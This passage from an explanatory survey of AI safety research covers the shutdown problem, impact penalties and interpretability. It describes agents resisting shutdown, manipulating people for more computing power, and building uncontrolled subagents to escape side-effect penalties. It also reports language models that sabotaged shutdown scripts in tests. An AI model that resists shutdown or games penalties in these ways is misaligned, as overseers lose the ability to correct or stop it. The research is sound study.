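Without the caution condition, an agent could meet the requirements by making itself indispensable, so that a well-informed human would never ask it to stop.

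An agent with utility indifference need not meet these conditions, partly because, as Carey and Everitt point out, it has no incentive to preserve a shutdown apparatus that is useful only during a shutdown.

Carey and Everitt's definition permits some things that its purpose would exclude. It covers only manipulation that affects shutdown, so an agent could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, provided that the overall result was good for them. The paper offers an algorithm that maximizes performance on a task subject to the definition's three conditions, and it provably works whenever some policy can meet them. However, checking vigilance and caution directly requires the human's true utility function, and designers who had that function could tell the agent to maximize it. Carey and Everitt say that this would not be a satisfactory solution, because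 corrigibility was meant to protect people from mistakes in the utility function.

### The dispute over the narrow problem

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, brought the question to a wider audience. Its online supplement, *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, poses the problem of describing an AI that switches from one utility function, U1, to another, U2, when someone presses a button. Yudkowsky and Soares say they ran workshops on this problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but that nobody came up with a really good idea.

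On 30 September 2025, Raemon reposted this text on the forum LessWrong in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. One commenter wrote that he had thought of a solution within minutes, then learned that it closely resembled Armstrong's utility indifference with a known tweak to avoid managing the news. He thought it "fully solves the narrow problem" of swapping the utility functions at any moment without giving the AI a reason to control the button, and he wondered why the book implied that the problem was still open.

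He illustrated the idea with two people in London. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If somebody presses it, a device compares Bob's travel times to the two places from where he is standing and adjusts his payment. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he receives an extra £10. The press never changes what he expects to earn, so he has no reason to seek or prevent it. Managing the news doesn't help him either, because if traffic delays him, the device calculates his payment from his delayed position and a press can't undo the setback.

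The commenter added that Bob would not take a slightly longer route passing near both places in case Alice changes his destination. He would refuse even if it added only a second, because the device would compensate him for any delay the change caused. The commenter presented this as a sign of how completely indifferent Bob was. But an AI like Bob would not give up anything to prepare for a shutdown either, which is the failure that Soares and colleagues proved in 2015.

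He seems to have received no direct reply, but the supplement contains much of an answer. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wanted an AI that would preserve the code for switching functions and install the same button on any robots it built. They also argue that the clever ideas they have seen for this problem tend to be equivalent to an AI that believes nobody can press the button. Another participant in the thread asked for their views on a proposal by John Wentworth, which may avoid that failure because it uses interventions.

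The commenter solved the problem as he had defined it. His definition closely follows the supplement's opening description, but the requirements that Bob fails come a few paragraphs later. Arbital had called the switch a crisp subproblem of corrigibility whose solution might teach researchers how to avert other kinds of resistance. Yudkowsky and Soares now somewhat regret presenting the problem as a choice between normal operation and shutdown. They say it was really about an AI that learns its preferences from people without tampering with the process, and they wish they had called it something like "the preference-learning problem". They had left out much of what they cared about when they simplified the task to attract outsiders.

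### Conditions that no agent can meet together

Some of the difficulty comes from the requirements. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* formalizes two that look reasonable. "Weak indifference" requires the agent to prefer one action over another if it gives higher expected utility both when an event happens and when it doesn't. An agent that violated this requirement would sometimes have reason to influence the event. "Sane pure bets" requires the agent to prefer the action with higher expected utility when two actions make the event equally likely.

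The proof uses a war between Northland and Southland. The agent should not care who wins, but it can bet on the result by sending a letter to either country. The courier is an eloquent pacifist who will probably persuade the king he visits to surrender, and he charges 0.1 to carry a bet against that king's country.

| Letter goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
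|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

Suppose the agent plans to send a letter to Northland with a bet on Northland. Sane pure bets requires it to bet on Southland instead, since 0.8 is more than 0.1. Weak indifference then requires it to send that bet to Southland, which saves 0.1 whoever wins. With the letter now going to Southland, sane pure bets requires a bet on Northland. Weak indifference then requires the agent to send that bet to Northland, which was its original plan. Any agent that satisfies both conditions must therefore have circular preferences.

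For the shutdown problem, the event is a press of the button. The 2015 agent satisfies weak indifference, so it would accept terrible bets, such as one that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even if a press is very likely. Causal indifference can also lead to bad bets. An agent that gives each country's victory a fixed weight of one half values the two bets on the courier's host country at 0.5 and the other two at 0.4, so it chooses a bet with an expected utility of 0.1 over one with 0.8.

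A commenter on the proof questioned whether designers should want an AI to satisfy the sane pure bets condition. Suppose an AI whose task is to raise human intelligence could either run careful studies or release a virus that raises intelligence sooner and also makes people love the AI. If neither plan is likely to lead to a shutdown, sane pure bets favours the virus. On this view, the condition doesn't describe what people want from a useful agent, and little may be lost by giving it up.

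*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that also apply to agents that don't maximize expected utility. Roughly, the First Theorem is that an agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. The theorem requires that the agent think at least one step ahead, prefer higher chances of the outcomes it prefers, and meet some consistency conditions.

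The Second Theorem shows that such preferences are hard to avoid. Suppose an agent finds facts, and prefers more facts to fewer when comparing two lives of the same length. It could find 0 to 5 facts in a short life or a long one, so there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must prefer a long life with three facts to a short life with three. It can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, so it has a preference between the short life and the long one in at least 30.

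The Third Theorem concerns patience. Suppose an agent would rather find 4 facts today and 8 tomorrow than 5 on each day, and would rather find 5 on each day than find 5 today and then shut down. It must then prefer finding 4 today and 8 tomorrow to finding 5 today and shutting down, so it will give up a fact today to avoid a shutdown tomorrow. Patience is part of what makes an agent useful, but more patient agents will give up more facts today to avoid shutdown.

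### Proposals that drop a premise

Thornley looks for a solution by going through the theorems' conditions. For each one, he asks whether designers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would help. On a first look, he finds no condition where both answers are clearly yes, but he decides to explore Completeness.

An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them. If it is indifferent, adding a small bonus to either option makes it prefer that one. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two options even after one is slightly improved, like a person who can't choose between two careers and still can't when one offers slightly more money. In one version of the proposal, the agent has preferences only between lives of the same length, so it has no preference that would lead it to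 spend resources to get a longer or shorter one. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* reaches a similar idea by looking at behaviour. If an agent turns down every opportunity to spend resources on getting the button pressed or left alone, its choices reveal incomplete preferences.

The main objection is that an agent with incomplete preferences might not keep them. Incomplete preferences can expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave it worse off. In the discussion under *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, one participant argued that a very capable agent would face pressure to rewrite itself to prevent this. Another replied that people don't need agents immune to every money pump, and that developers could probably train them not to complete their preferences. Another commenter noted that an agent with incomplete preferences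 also needs a rule for making decisions, and that only some rules would keep it open to shutdown. All of these are predictions about training. The proposal also leaves out the 2015 desideratum about building other agents.

Other proposals drop the requirement that the agent must not want to be shut down. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) considers an AI whose goal is to shut down. The designers keep its shutdown button in a safe that can be opened only by breaking cryptographic codes, and offer the AI access in return for completing tasks. An AI that cannot hack has to complete the tasks to reach the button, while one that learns to hack can open the safe and shut itself down.

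Soares and colleagues had already objected that an agent that wants to be shut down but can't reach its button may harm people until they press it. Goldstein replies that a newly capable AI would use its abilities to open the safe holding the button instead of using them on humans. This works only if opening the safe is easier than coercing people. An AI that learned to threaten people before it learned to break codes would have a reason to make threats.

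Max Harms's proposal, "Corrigibility as a Singular Target", instead gives the AI no aim other than corrigibility, so it has no separate task that a shutdown would interrupt. A critic in the LessWrong thread objected that an AI with some other goal would behave the same way during tests, so developers couldn't tell the two apart. Harms answered that there are theoretical arguments for a nearly corrigible AI becoming fully corrigible and for it becoming less so, and that researchers would have to test which is right. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers had yet done this.

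### An agent with a ranked list of values

The off-switch game drops the assumption that an agent knows its goal. In an example from Stuart Russell, a robot could book its owner a hotel whose value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, she refuses whenever the value is negative, and the average rises to 18. The robot therefore gains by letting her stop it. *Human Control* reports that such agents may ignore instructions if the human is not fully rational or the agents' initial beliefs are inaccurate.

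Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), aims to avoid these weaknesses. He considers a class of environments where an agent can shut down, tamper with its reward, or reach disasters that its reward function scores as good. He proves that no agent that maximizes a single stream of reward can meet all five desiderata in every environment of this class. His agent has five separate scores, for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that the task score can't outweigh the four safety scores.

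For example, suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and task utility ranges from −1 to 1. Waiting for approval scores +10 and acting without it scores −10, a difference of 20. By acting, the agent could gain at most 12 on truthfulness, 5 on irreversible effects and 2 on the task, a total of 19, so it always waits. Nayebi proves that a single-step agent with suitable weights meets every desideratum except the one about building other agents, which doesn't arise in a single step. For longer runs, he bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies, or takes an irreversible step, even if it has learned its scores imperfectly.

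These guarantees have drawbacks. The agent asks permission for everything, so a person has to be present and paying attention. The 2015 design failed the desideratum about building other agents. Nayebi meets it by defining agent creation so that the new agent inherits the same values. This is a reasonable rule for engineers to adopt, but it assumes the behaviour that Soares and colleagues wanted to explain. Nayebi also shows that an agent can be corrigible and still do harm on average. His guarantee that humans benefit over many steps applies only if the worst-case task utility on safe runs is at least the highest utility available in one step, which is very demanding. He says the work is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

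### How much progress this is

The mathematics has improved, with results that build on one another. Researchers know how to stop an agent from managing the news and how to make it prepare for a shutdown, and they have identified pairs of requirements that should not be imposed together. Carey and Everitt's caution condition excludes a kind of manipulation that the 2015 desiderata don't mention.

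The later designs have also moved away from the original purpose. Soares and colleagues wanted a system that understands that it may be flawed, and none of these designs includes a method for building one. Researchers found the problems of blackmail, uninformed overseers and manipulation for more computing power by thinking about examples, each after someone had changed the statement to remove an earlier problem. They may have missed others.

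Some critics doubt that the agents in these proofs are the right ones to study. A commenter in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* wrote that research mature enough to support the book's claims would look like 20 papers, each proving impossibility theorems under weaker assumptions and mapping the ways around them. Another cited Neel Nanda's analysis of tests in which language models had sabotaged a shutdown script. Resistance fell to zero when the prompts ranked allowing a shutdown above finishing the task. A researcher at Palisade, which ran the original tests, replied that some models still resisted when given explicit priority instructions, and that moving the instructions from the user prompt to the developer prompt made resistance more common. Developers had not trained the tested models to satisfy any of the conditions above, so the tests can't show whether such training would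 work.

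## Penalties for side effects

A shutdown button lets people stop an agent whose utility function turns out to be wrong, but the agent may do irreversible damage before anyone presses it. Another line of research tries to limit this damage in advance. Its purpose is for an agent to do its task without needlessly breaking things. Designers can't list everything that a robot should leave alone as it carries a box across a room, so researchers looked for a general penalty that would also protect things nobody thought to mention.

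Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as:

r(s_t, a_t) − β × d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world, and s′ is a baseline state for comparison. The deviation d measures how far s is from s′, and the weight β sets how heavily that deviation is penalized. A penalty is more flexible than a ban because a large enough reward can outweigh it. An agent can still break eggs to make an omelette, but breaking a vase to save a few seconds earns too little reward to outweigh the penalty.

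### Three baselines

The designers have to choose what to compare the world with:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in the current step, after acting as it really did until then.

The starting state is a poor baseline when the world changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer. The agent has an incentive to take the dish off the belt, because nobody can restore the starting state once the customer eats the sushi. They call this interference. The inaction baseline removes the incentive, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

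### Two measures of deviation

An obvious measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But this measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

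The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. In the undiscounted version, it is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 otherwise. The discounted version also gives a lower value to states that take longer to reach.

Suppose a room contains two vases, so there are four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. An agent that starts with both intact can reach all four. After it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach two of them, so the deviation from the starting state is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. If it also breaks the second, it can no longer reach three, and the deviation rises to 0.75.

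Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, reason that if an agent keeps its ability to pursue many different goals, it will probably keep its ability to pursue the correct one, even if nobody has written that goal down yet. Their penalty for taking action a in state s is:

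Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward that the agent could expect from auxiliary function i after taking the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximizes:

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) ÷ Scale(s)

Scale(s) is the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), and λ is the weight. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent about to be switched off could disable the switch without penalty, because staying on increases its ability to pursue nearly every goal.

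### Saving a vase in order to break it

The inaction baseline fails when the task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break at step 5 of a 20-step episode, and the agent earns 1 for taking it off the belt. For simplicity, let the deviation be 1 in each step where the vase's state (intact or broken) differs from its state under inaction, and 0 otherwise.

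If the agent takes the vase off at step 3 and leaves it on the floor, the world differs from the baseline for 16 steps, from step 5 to step 20. If the agent puts the vase back at step 4, the vase breaks at step 6, and the world differs only in step 5.

| Plan | Total reward | With β = 0.01 | With β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never touch the vase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Save it and leave it safe | 1 − 16β | 0.84 | 0.20 |
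| Save it, then put it back | 1 − β | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Putting the vase back scores 15β higher than leaving it safe, so it is better for every positive weight β. Raising the weight widens the gap, and above β = 1 the agent doesn't save the vase at all. Krakovna and colleagues call saving the vase and then putting it back "offsetting". An agent that does this meets the statement very well, because it completes its task and leaves the world almost exactly as it would have been without the agent. But the vase is broken, and an agent with no penalty would have had no reason to break it.

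Stepwise inaction penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it. Taking the vase off the belt incurs a penalty of β, and doing nothing afterwards adds no penalty. Putting the vase back is a new change and adds another β, as long as the measure covers enough future steps to include the fall. The agent therefore earns 1 − β if it leaves the vase safe and 1 − 2β if it puts the vase back.

### What the simulations found

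Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents in small grid worlds and tested each penalty at eight weights from 0.1 to 300. They scaled the scores so that 1 was the best possible behaviour and 0 the unwanted behaviour. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. With either inaction baseline, they left it there.

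In the vase world, an agent without a penalty scored 0.98. With discounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline, the agent scored 0 even at the best of the eight weights, because it saved the vase and then put it back. Every penalty did well with the stepwise inaction baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability also avoided this offsetting under the inaction baseline, if it counted only losses of reachability. An intact vase can still be broken later, so saving it makes no state unreachable and the agent has no penalty to offset.

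Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison that replaced the sushi with a pallet moving towards a person and also included an off switch that the agent could disable. The full form of AUP used stepwise inaction, counted both gains and losses, and looked several steps ahead.

| Agent | Left the saved vase safe | Let the pallet pass | Left the off switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, full form | Yes | Yes | Yes |
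| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | No | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, counting only losses | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUP, looking one step ahead | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | No | Yes | No |
| No penalty | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent with no penalty also pushed a crate into a corner and bumped into a person, and the full agent avoided both. Five random auxiliary functions were enough. Reaching the goal ended the episode, and with it the agent's ability to pursue anything else, so the total reward for reaching it was 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty weight. With λ above 1, the agent never went to the goal.

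These experiments are good evidence about the incentives each design creates, because the worlds are so small that the cause of each failure is clear, but they are weak evidence that a design is safe elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues call avoiding these behaviours a bare minimum, and say that computing relative reachability exactly is impractical beyond grid worlds.

They also found a gap in stepwise inaction. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Delayed effects are another difficulty. An agent that opens a window to do its job should close it before rain comes in, but closing it is also a form of offsetting. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020)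 discusses this conflict between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding bad incentives to offset.

### Building a second agent

Armstrong, who proposed utility indifference, found a more general loophole. AUP measures what the agent itself could do, but the agent may also be able to get things done through another agent. His post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a grid world with a blue button and a red button. The agent earns its reward when any robot reaches the blue button, and its penalty depends on how quickly the agent could reach the red one. The parts of a second robot, or subagent, lie beside the agent.

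Under stepwise inaction with a one-step comparison, the agent can proceed as follows:

1. It assembles the subagent without legs. The agent's own shortest route to the red button stays the same, so there is no penalty.
2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then carry out any plan the agent likes.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the subagent on. During the two idle turns the subagent can neither help nor hinder an agent that heads straight for the red button, so the measured ability still hasn't changed.
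4. From then on, the agent does nothing. Doing nothing is the baseline, so the penalty is zero in every later step, whatever the subagent does.

The inaction baseline leaves a narrower loophole, in which the agent builds a subagent to act for it. Suppose the penalty counts only gains in ability, and the agent starts 8 moves from the red button. The direct route to the blue button passes close to the red one, which would increase the agent's ability to reach it, so the agent has to take a 28-turn detour to avoid the penalty. A subagent could take the direct route in 9 turns. With a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.75 by the detour and 0.91 by the direct route, so the agent gains if it can build the subagent in fewer than 19 turns. The subagent may come within one move of the red button, but this adds no penalty because the penalty measures only the agent's own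 ability, and the agent is still 8 moves away.

This works only if the agent can't control the subagent. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south", the agent could get the red button pressed in one turn, and the penalty would rise. So the penalty gives the agent a reason to release a subagent it can't control. The subagent still has to avoid pressing the red button, so the penalty still discourages pressing it but no longer discourages gaining the ability to press it.

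A penalty on lost ability works better. If the agent has to give the subagent its own legs, it can no longer reach the red button, and it is penalized for that. Armstrong thinks subagents undermine the spirit of AUP, which was meant to limit an agent's power, much more than they undermine the spirit of relative reachability. An agent could also get around AUP without a subagent. If it could stop itself from turning while it walked, it could go straight past the red button without a penalty, because it would never be able to reach the button.

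This argument is theoretical. Armstrong designed the trick himself and does not report any trained agent discovering it. He claims the mathematics carries over to other worlds, although an agent would have to satisfy many more constraints if there were many auxiliary functions. He expects a powerful agent to manage this, and the agent would only need to reduce the penalty, not remove it.

### Replies and repairs

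One natural fix is to include the subagent's abilities in the penalty, but the designers would then have to define a subagent. Armstrong points out that the agent could use a boulder rolling in the right direction, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could do if it decided to turn.

A commenter on his post suggested deleting the comparison with inaction from the AUP formula, but noted that the agent would then have an incentive to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. Another commenter disputed this for worlds the agent can observe fully. He also argued that simple measures already scale to complex environments, and that working out who is responsible for an effect is a distraction.

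The original paper by Krakovna and colleagues had already proposed comparing what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on. This catches a subagent that waits two turns and then acts without restraint. According to Armstrong, the measure then behaves like the inaction baseline from the moment the subagent exists. The subagent still has to respect some limits, but only the weaker ones on what it does. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* finds that under the inaction baseline a subagent makes no difference to a measure that doesn't refer to the agent's own abilities. Choosing such a measure closes the loophole, but it gives up AUP's limit on power and brings back the baseline that led agents to break the vase.

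*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes rewarding the agent for staying able to do other tasks later. The method uses a baseline policy to filter out outcomes that the agent did not cause, and the paper proves that this avoids interference in worlds without randomness. Designers have to supply the baseline policy, and the paper leaves the choice of policy to future work. A 2021 review by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concludes that important challenges remain despite promising early results.

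### Side effects in language-model agents

Language-model agents now send emails and edit records, sometimes with side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and found that 12.8 per cent of the runs that met the goal also made a change the user had not authorized. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the model guessed instead of asking. On clear requests, the rate was 4.1 per cent.

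Training may not correct this. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) added unrequested changes to correct runs on two agent benchmarks. In one AppWorld task, the automatic check accepted a run that sent a colleague the same payment request twice, and three published training methods that use such checks would have given the run full reward. Counting the new requests fixed this check. Abrich wrote the changes by hand, so the results don't show how often agents make such changes.

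*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents at evaluation time. Two studies from 2026 did test penalties. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained a small model to work in a command line and penalized it whenever a fixed rule identified a destructive command. The model committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 when trained on the outcome alone. Task success was only around 10 per cent in both cases. When they used a penalty with no reward for the outcome, success fell to zero in every run, because the easiest way to avoid a penalty is to do nothing. The method is effective against damage that someone can describe in advance, whereas Krakovna and Turner wanted a penalty that would cover damage that no one can describe in advance.

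*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) stays closer to AUP. It replaces the auxiliary reward functions with weaker language models that score each action, and penalizes an action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default. The penalty's weight rises after a violation and falls after a safe step, which keeps the long-run rate of violations near a chosen target. In a text adventure from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical choices, an agent with no penalty committed violations in 21.5 per cent of steps and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target of 15 per cent, the violation rate was 12.7 per cent and the reward was 55.5. With a target of 5 per cent, the rate was 6.2 per cent and the reward was 39.5. The method also kept violations near the target in a test on coding tasks.

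Overman and Bayati can prove a limit on violations because they assume more than Turner and colleagues did. They need somebody to define a violation, report each one to the system, and supply a default action that is always safe. They warn that controlling the long-run rate of violations is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. The games can't test Armstrong's loophole, because a player who chooses from about five listed actions can't build a subagent.

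## A definition of "this network implements this algorithm" that any network can meet

Utility indifference and impact penalties are meant to give an agent safe goals before it acts. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computation an already trained network performs. Safety researchers hope to use it to find dangerous reasoning or a hidden backdoor before it does harm.

A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons, each holding a number called its activation, and anyone with the network can read every number. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that these numbers explain everything the network does, but in terms nobody can understand. They want a simple algorithm that uses human concepts and is faithful to the network, and they want to rule out "just-so" stories with no connection to its internal workings. This requires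 a definition of when a network implements an algorithm.

### Swapping a variable on both sides

Causal abstraction defines this through interventions on both the network and the algorithm. The algorithm has inputs, an output and intermediate variables. An alignment map matches each intermediate variable to some part of the network's hidden state, meaning the activations in a layer. The test uses two inputs, called the base and the source:

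1. Run the algorithm on both inputs.
2. Run it on the base again, but replace the intermediate variable with its value from the source run, and note the answer.
3. Do the same in the network, replacing the matching part of the base's hidden state with the source's.
4. Compare the two answers.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the answers agree.

Networks often spread a concept over many neurons, so swapping individual neurons may not isolate it. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the usual remedy, distributed alignment search, which rotates both hidden states into new coordinates, swaps some coordinates, and rotates back before the network continues. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match the algorithm's, so the map itself is optimized to pass the test.

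### A network with two inputs

Suppose a network has inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons, h1 = a + b and h2 = a − b. Its output is 1.5 × h1 + 0.5 × h2, which equals 2a + b. The proposed algorithm first computes v = 2a and then outputs v + b.

Let the base be a = 0, b = 1 and the source be a = 1, b = 0. The source's v is 2, so after the swap the algorithm outputs 2 + 1 = 3. In the network, the hidden state (h1, h2) is (1, −1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Swapping the first neuron leaves the output at 1, and swapping the second changes it to 2, so neither swap gives 3.

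An alignment map can use better coordinates: half the sum of the two neurons, which is a, and half their difference, which is b. In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), and swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1). The corresponding hidden state is (2, 0), and the network outputs 3, as it should. The four possible inputs give 16 pairs of base and source, and with this map the network agrees with the algorithm on all of them. Swapping either neuron directly works only for the four pairs in which base and source are identical.

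A different algorithm sets v to 1 if a and b differ and to 0 otherwise, then outputs v if a is 0 and 3 − v if a is 1. It gives the right answer for every input, but the network has no neuron, or weighted sum of neurons, that records whether a and b differ.

A map with no restrictions can still pass the test. It can number the network's four hidden states from 1 to 4 and write each state's number in both new coordinates, giving (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). A swap between different inputs then produces a pair such as (3, 2), which never occurs otherwise, so the map can translate it back into any unused hidden state. The pair identifies the source and the base, which together determine the algorithm's answer, and infinitely many hidden states make the network give that answer. Translating each pair into one of these states gives an accuracy of 16 out of 16, even though the map, rather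 than the network, is computing the algorithm's answers.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a similar trick works in general. If alignment maps can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task is a perfect causal abstraction of every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- **Countable inputs:** someone could list the possible inputs one by one, as with text or digital images.
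- **No lost information:** two different inputs never give the same hidden state in any layer.
- **Reachable answers:** in every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible answer.
- **Enough room:** the network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- **Competence:** the network solves the task.

These assumptions are mild. The researchers proved that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, preserve all information about the input with probability one when their weights are random starting values, if rounding is ignored. The assumption about reachable answers can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.

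The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Countable inputs produce only countably many hidden states, whereas a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so the map can encode the entire hidden state in every coordinate. The spare neuron stores the algorithm's earlier variables when a swap overwrites the other neurons, so after any swap the layer contains enough information to determine the algorithm's answer. Uncountably many hidden states lead to each answer, so the map can assign every swapped state to an unused hidden state that leads to the right one.

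The theorem covers the version of causal abstraction that researchers normally test, in which the swapped values come from real inputs. If the maps are unrestricted, researchers can't tell from perfect accuracy on this test which algorithm a competent network uses. Restricting the maps avoids this problem, but the right restriction depends on how networks encode information, which researchers don't know. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

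### Random networks as a control

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one, using three kinds of map: one that left the neurons as they were, a linear one, and a non-linear one made from a small reversible neural network whose size they could vary.

In one task, a network received four groups of four numbers and had to decide whether the first two groups matched and the last two also matched, or neither pair did. A network with three layers of 16 neurons learned this almost perfectly. When linear maps were used to match the network to an algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the results, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer. Researchers might take this drop as a clue to where the network keeps its intermediate results. With a 10-layer non-linear map, however, accuracy was close to perfect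 in every layer. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80 per cent.

Non-linear maps did not always succeed. For an algorithm that copies the first group of numbers, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent, which is chance. When trained on 1.28 million examples, the map could not get above 55 per cent even on those examples, but when trained on only 1,000, it exceeded 99 per cent on them. The researchers concluded that the map was probably too small to learn the complicated function in their proof.

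In another experiment, the researchers trained each network to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one it used. The task was to evaluate "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R each depend on whether two groups of numbers match. An equivalent method is "Q and (P or R)". When they trained a network to use the first method, linear maps gave that method a perfect score in the second layer and the other about 75 per cent. When they trained a network to use the second, linear maps gave the second a perfect score and the first about 65 per cent. Non-linear maps scored both methods almost equally well in each case, so the scores didn't show which method the network had been trained to use.

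The language-model task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the 160-million and 410-million models learned the task. But with non-linear maps, randomly initialized models of every size reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy. The two smallest models scored lower after training than before it.

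The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage, including before the model had any training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only as the model's training advanced, and linear maps came close only once it was complete.

These random models don't meet the theorem's assumption of competence, so the proof doesn't cover this result. A random network still preserves information about its input, and the map can learn to do the remaining computation. Random networks are a useful test for degenerate solutions because an untrained network has not learned any algorithm. If a method finds one there as accurately as in a trained network, its accuracy must come from something other than what the network learned.

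### Many explanations for one small network

Several explanations can pass even without powerful maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained networks small enough to check almost every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and found 85 that worked perfectly. They then counted the ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistently with their activations. There were 536 on average, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. One computes "A or B" and "not both", and returns true if both hold. The other computes "B but not A" and "A but not B", and returns true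 if either holds. Both algorithms had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. The researchers could not check every explanation for bigger networks, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

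Méloux and colleagues call this a failure of identifiability, because the criteria don't single out one explanation. They also ask whether this matters, since an engineer who only needs to predict or control a network's behaviour could use any explanation that works. They note that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. The differences could matter a great deal for finding unsafe reasoning, though, because two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on an untested one, such as a backdoor trigger.

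### Requiring linear maps

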